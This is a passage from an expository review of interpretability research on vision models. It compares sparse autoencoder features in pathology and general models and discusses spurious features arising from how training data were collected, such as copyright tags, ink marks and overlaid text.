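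Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, extended the comparison to eight pathology models and three general ones (CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3). They fitted an autoencoder to each model in the same way, on the same 1.29 million tissue image patches. Because larger models produced more candidate features, and so more chances of a match, the researchers sorted each model's features into 3,000 groups.

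Instead of asking people to name the features, they used measurements of gene activity from the same tissue. Certain genes are active mainly in one type of cell and so show where those cells are. For a group of features g and a cell type s, the quality of the match is

Q = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s),

where ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the activity of the marker genes across the tissue. U is a penalty for also following other cell types, beyond what is expected because different cells occur in the same places.

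Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with T cells, and T cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells. A group that followed only T cells would then have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with B cells. If the actual correlation is 0.4, the excess is 0.1. U is the root mean square of these excesses over all the other cell types, so if each were 0.1, U would be 0.1 and Q would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

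The pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371 and the general models between 0.214 and 0.232, averaged over 52 cell types with groups of related types weighted equally. Every model used the same fitting images, so those images cannot explain why all the pathology models did better. The difference was largest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for general ones.

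For 14 of the 52 cell types, however, the two kinds of model differed by no more than 0.05 in average correlation. For seven of these, including T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells, both kinds had features that correlated well with the cell type. Researchers who examined only a pathology model might have attributed such features to its training, even though an autoencoder can also find them in a model trained on everyday photographs.

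Le and colleagues found a strong lymphocyte feature only in the pathology model, but Vilars and colleagues found that general models track T cells and B cells, the main kinds of lymphocyte, about as well as pathology models do. Differences in method could explain this. Vilars and colleagues used gene activity instead of cell counts, image patches that covered more tissue, and general models trained on far more than ImageNet. Whether a feature counts as specialist may therefore depend on which general model it is compared with.

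The pathology models also differ from the general ones in size, design and details of training, so Vilars and colleagues do not fully isolate the effect of the training images. Le and colleagues come closer with two models of matching design, but they have only one model of each kind. Larger catalogues of features do not solve this problem. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026) describes an atlas of tissue features based on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer, but Vilars and colleagues point out that it covers a single model.

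### Accidents of collection

Some features reflect how people made or gathered the images. In PLUTO, Le and colleagues found features for marker ink on the slide, leftover stain, blur, tissue folds and cutting damage. Their comparison with the ImageNet model covered only cell counts, so it does not show whether the ink feature required training on slides. Features learned from ordinary photographs may easily detect a dark patch of ink.

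*Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, gives a well-known example from a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers used an early form of feature visualization to see what the classifier had learned about dumbbells, and the dumbbells in the resulting images had arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The images show that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell", but the researchers' explanation is an inference. Testing it would require retraining the network with added photographs of dumbbells on the floor or on a rack.

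In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to the answers of a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. In some pictures, these pixels belonged to a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the training photographs of horses had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier identified the car as a horse.

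This is much stronger evidence than the dumbbell case because the researchers found the tag in the training images and showed that it changed the classifier's answer. They did not retrain the classifier without the tags, but it is hard to think of another reason it would associate them with horses. However, the classifier was an older type that used hand-designed image features, so this case concerns a decision rather than a detector in a later layer.

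CLIP has a unit for watermarks, which Goh and colleagues list without tracing it to particular images. They also tested how text laid over a picture affects the model's answer. When "iPod" was written eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. Web images often contain words that also appear in their captions, so responding to text would help CLIP match the two. This likely explains the behaviour, but the test shows only that CLIP relies on text.

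OpenAI describes a unit in CLIP for the Middle East that is also associated with terrorism, and one for immigration that responds to Latin America. The company attributes such associations to the training data, which came from the web, but the researchers did not remove the suspected images and captions to see whether the units would change.

### From single cases to general claims

A single case can prove that a kind of feature is possible. If the Spider-Man unit responds as described, it shows that a unit in a vision model can respond to a subject across photographs, drawings and text, not only to visual patterns.

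Individual cases cannot show how common such features are, because researchers choose them for being interesting or easy to interpret. Sharma chose eight features from the 100 that activated most strongly. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), a study of images used to grade prostate cancer, matched 69 features to tissue patterns that human readers had marked and left the other 1,979 unnamed. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 CLIP units and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. This rate does not measure how many of the interpretable units arose from something particular in the data.

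A case also cannot show what caused a feature if the suspected images, their captions and the training objective were never varied separately. For the Trump unit, researchers could train several models on a dataset without the pictures of Trump, and several more on a control dataset with the same number of other pictures removed. CLIP models differ in which people they have units for, so a single model without the Trump unit would be weak evidence.
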